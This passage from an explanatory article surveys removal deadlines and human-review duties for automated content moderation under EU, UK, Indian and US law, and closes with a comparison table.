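The EU's shortest deadline applies to terrorist content. Under a 2021 regulation, a platform must remove a post within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority, unless exceptional obstacles prevent it. Because an official has already judged the post, software can carry out the order without assessing the post. If the order comes from another country, the authority where the platform is based can take up to 72 hours to examine it, long after the deadline for removing the post.

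The same regulation requires platforms that are exposed to terrorist content to take their own measures against it. They do not have to use automated tools, but if they do, they need safeguards against removing lawful material, in particular "human oversight and verification". The wording does not explicitly require a person to verify every match, but a platform that never checked its software's decisions would clearly not comply.

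Copyright law also encourages automation. Under the Copyright Directive of 2019, a platform that has no licence for a film or song can be liable when users upload it, unless the platform has made its best efforts to keep out works that the owners have identified. Large platforms need an automated filter to do this. Article 17(9) gives users a complaint procedure, in which decisions to block or remove an upload "shall be subject to human review". Because the review applies directly to the decisions, the case for having a person look at each contested block is stronger than under the Digital Services Act.

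Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duty as a threat to free expression. The Court refused in 2022 but limited the duty's scope. A filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones would be incompatible with freedom of expression, and platforms can't be required to block an upload if they would have to assess for themselves whether it was unlawful. For example, a filter may recognise a whole film, but the law cannot make a platform decide at upload whether a clip is a parody.

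The Court had taken a similar approach in 2019, in a case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook. It allowed national courts to order a platform to remove copies of an illegal post, and posts with essentially the same message, as long as the platform did not have to assess the differences itself. Under both rulings, governments and courts can require a platform to use software to apply a judgement that someone has already made, but they can't require it to rule on new speech in advance. A platform that chooses to filter more must still meet the Digital Services Act's general duty to be diligent, objective and proportionate.

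A December 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice points the other way. Someone had placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already spread. The Court held that under the GDPR, the marketplace had to identify advertisements containing sensitive personal data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser was the person concerned or had that person's consent. On a busy site, software would probably have to screen every advertisement. The ruling concerned a marketplace, and it is less clear how far the duty extends to posts on social networks.

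The European Media Freedom Act requires a large platform to explain its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis, before suspending a recognised media service or restricting its content for breaking the platform's own rules. The law doesn't require a person to read the reply, but removing content automatically within seconds would defeat its purpose.

### Britain, India and the United States

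Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it, but sets no deadline in hours. Under the Act, human moderators, automated systems or both may judge whether a post is illegal. Ofcom, the regulator, published its first codes on illegal content in December 2024, and they took effect in March 2025. A platform that follows the codes counts as having met its duties, though it may choose other methods instead.

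The codes recommend hash matching for many services at risk of hosting child sexual abuse images. Moderators should review an appropriate proportion of the matches, not necessarily all of them. They should review more where the technology is less accurate and prioritize matches that are more likely to be wrong. This is close to the logic of the two-threshold rule, and it is the clearest official guidance on how to ration human checks.

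India has much shorter deadlines. Under amended rules that took effect in February 2026, platforms have three hours instead of 36 to remove unlawful content after a court or government order, and two hours instead of 24 to act on a complaint about intimate images. A judge or senior official has already examined the content before an order is issued, but the platform has to assess complaints itself, at any time of day and in any of India's languages. Many platforms will probably hide the image automatically and leave any human review for later.

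India has one of the more specific legal duties to oversee moderation software. Its rules expect large social media companies to use automated tools to find child sexual abuse, depictions of rape and copies of material they have already removed. The companies must provide appropriate human oversight and periodically review the tools for accuracy, fairness, bias and effects on privacy. People therefore have to audit how the tools perform, but they do not have to approve each removal.

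In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The person shown, or someone acting for them, must sign the request and state in good faith that the image was published without consent. The Act doesn't require human review or an appeal for the user who posted the image.

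Forty-eight hours is long enough for a person to review each request. A platform that received 10,000 requests a day could spend ten minutes on each with about 210 reviewers. But the penalties discourage careful review. A platform that wrongly refuses a request risks action by the Federal Trade Commission, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from liability. Under the two-threshold rule, the company's loss from a wrong removal is close to zero, so its cheapest policy is to remove whatever anyone reports. That may be tolerable for a few hours when the alternative is a leaked nude spreading, but the Act gives the platform no reason to review the removal afterwards.

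| Law | Time limit for removal | Who must look, and at what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | No fixed number of hours | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints; whether they must see each one is disputed | After a user complains |
| EU terrorist content regulation | One hour after an order | An official judges the post; people oversee the platform's automated tools | Before the order; while the tools are in use |
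| EU Copyright Directive | Promptly after the owner's notice | A person reviews the contested block or removal | After a user complains |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None | Someone who can change the outcome reviews a decision with serious effects, unless a law provides other safeguards | At the user's request |
| UK Online Safety Act and codes | Swiftly | Moderators review a proportion of matches with known child abuse images | After the match |
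| India's IT rules | Three hours after an order, two for intimate images | A judge or official examines what an order covers; people review the automated tools | Before the order; periodically |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours after a valid request | Nobody has to | Never |
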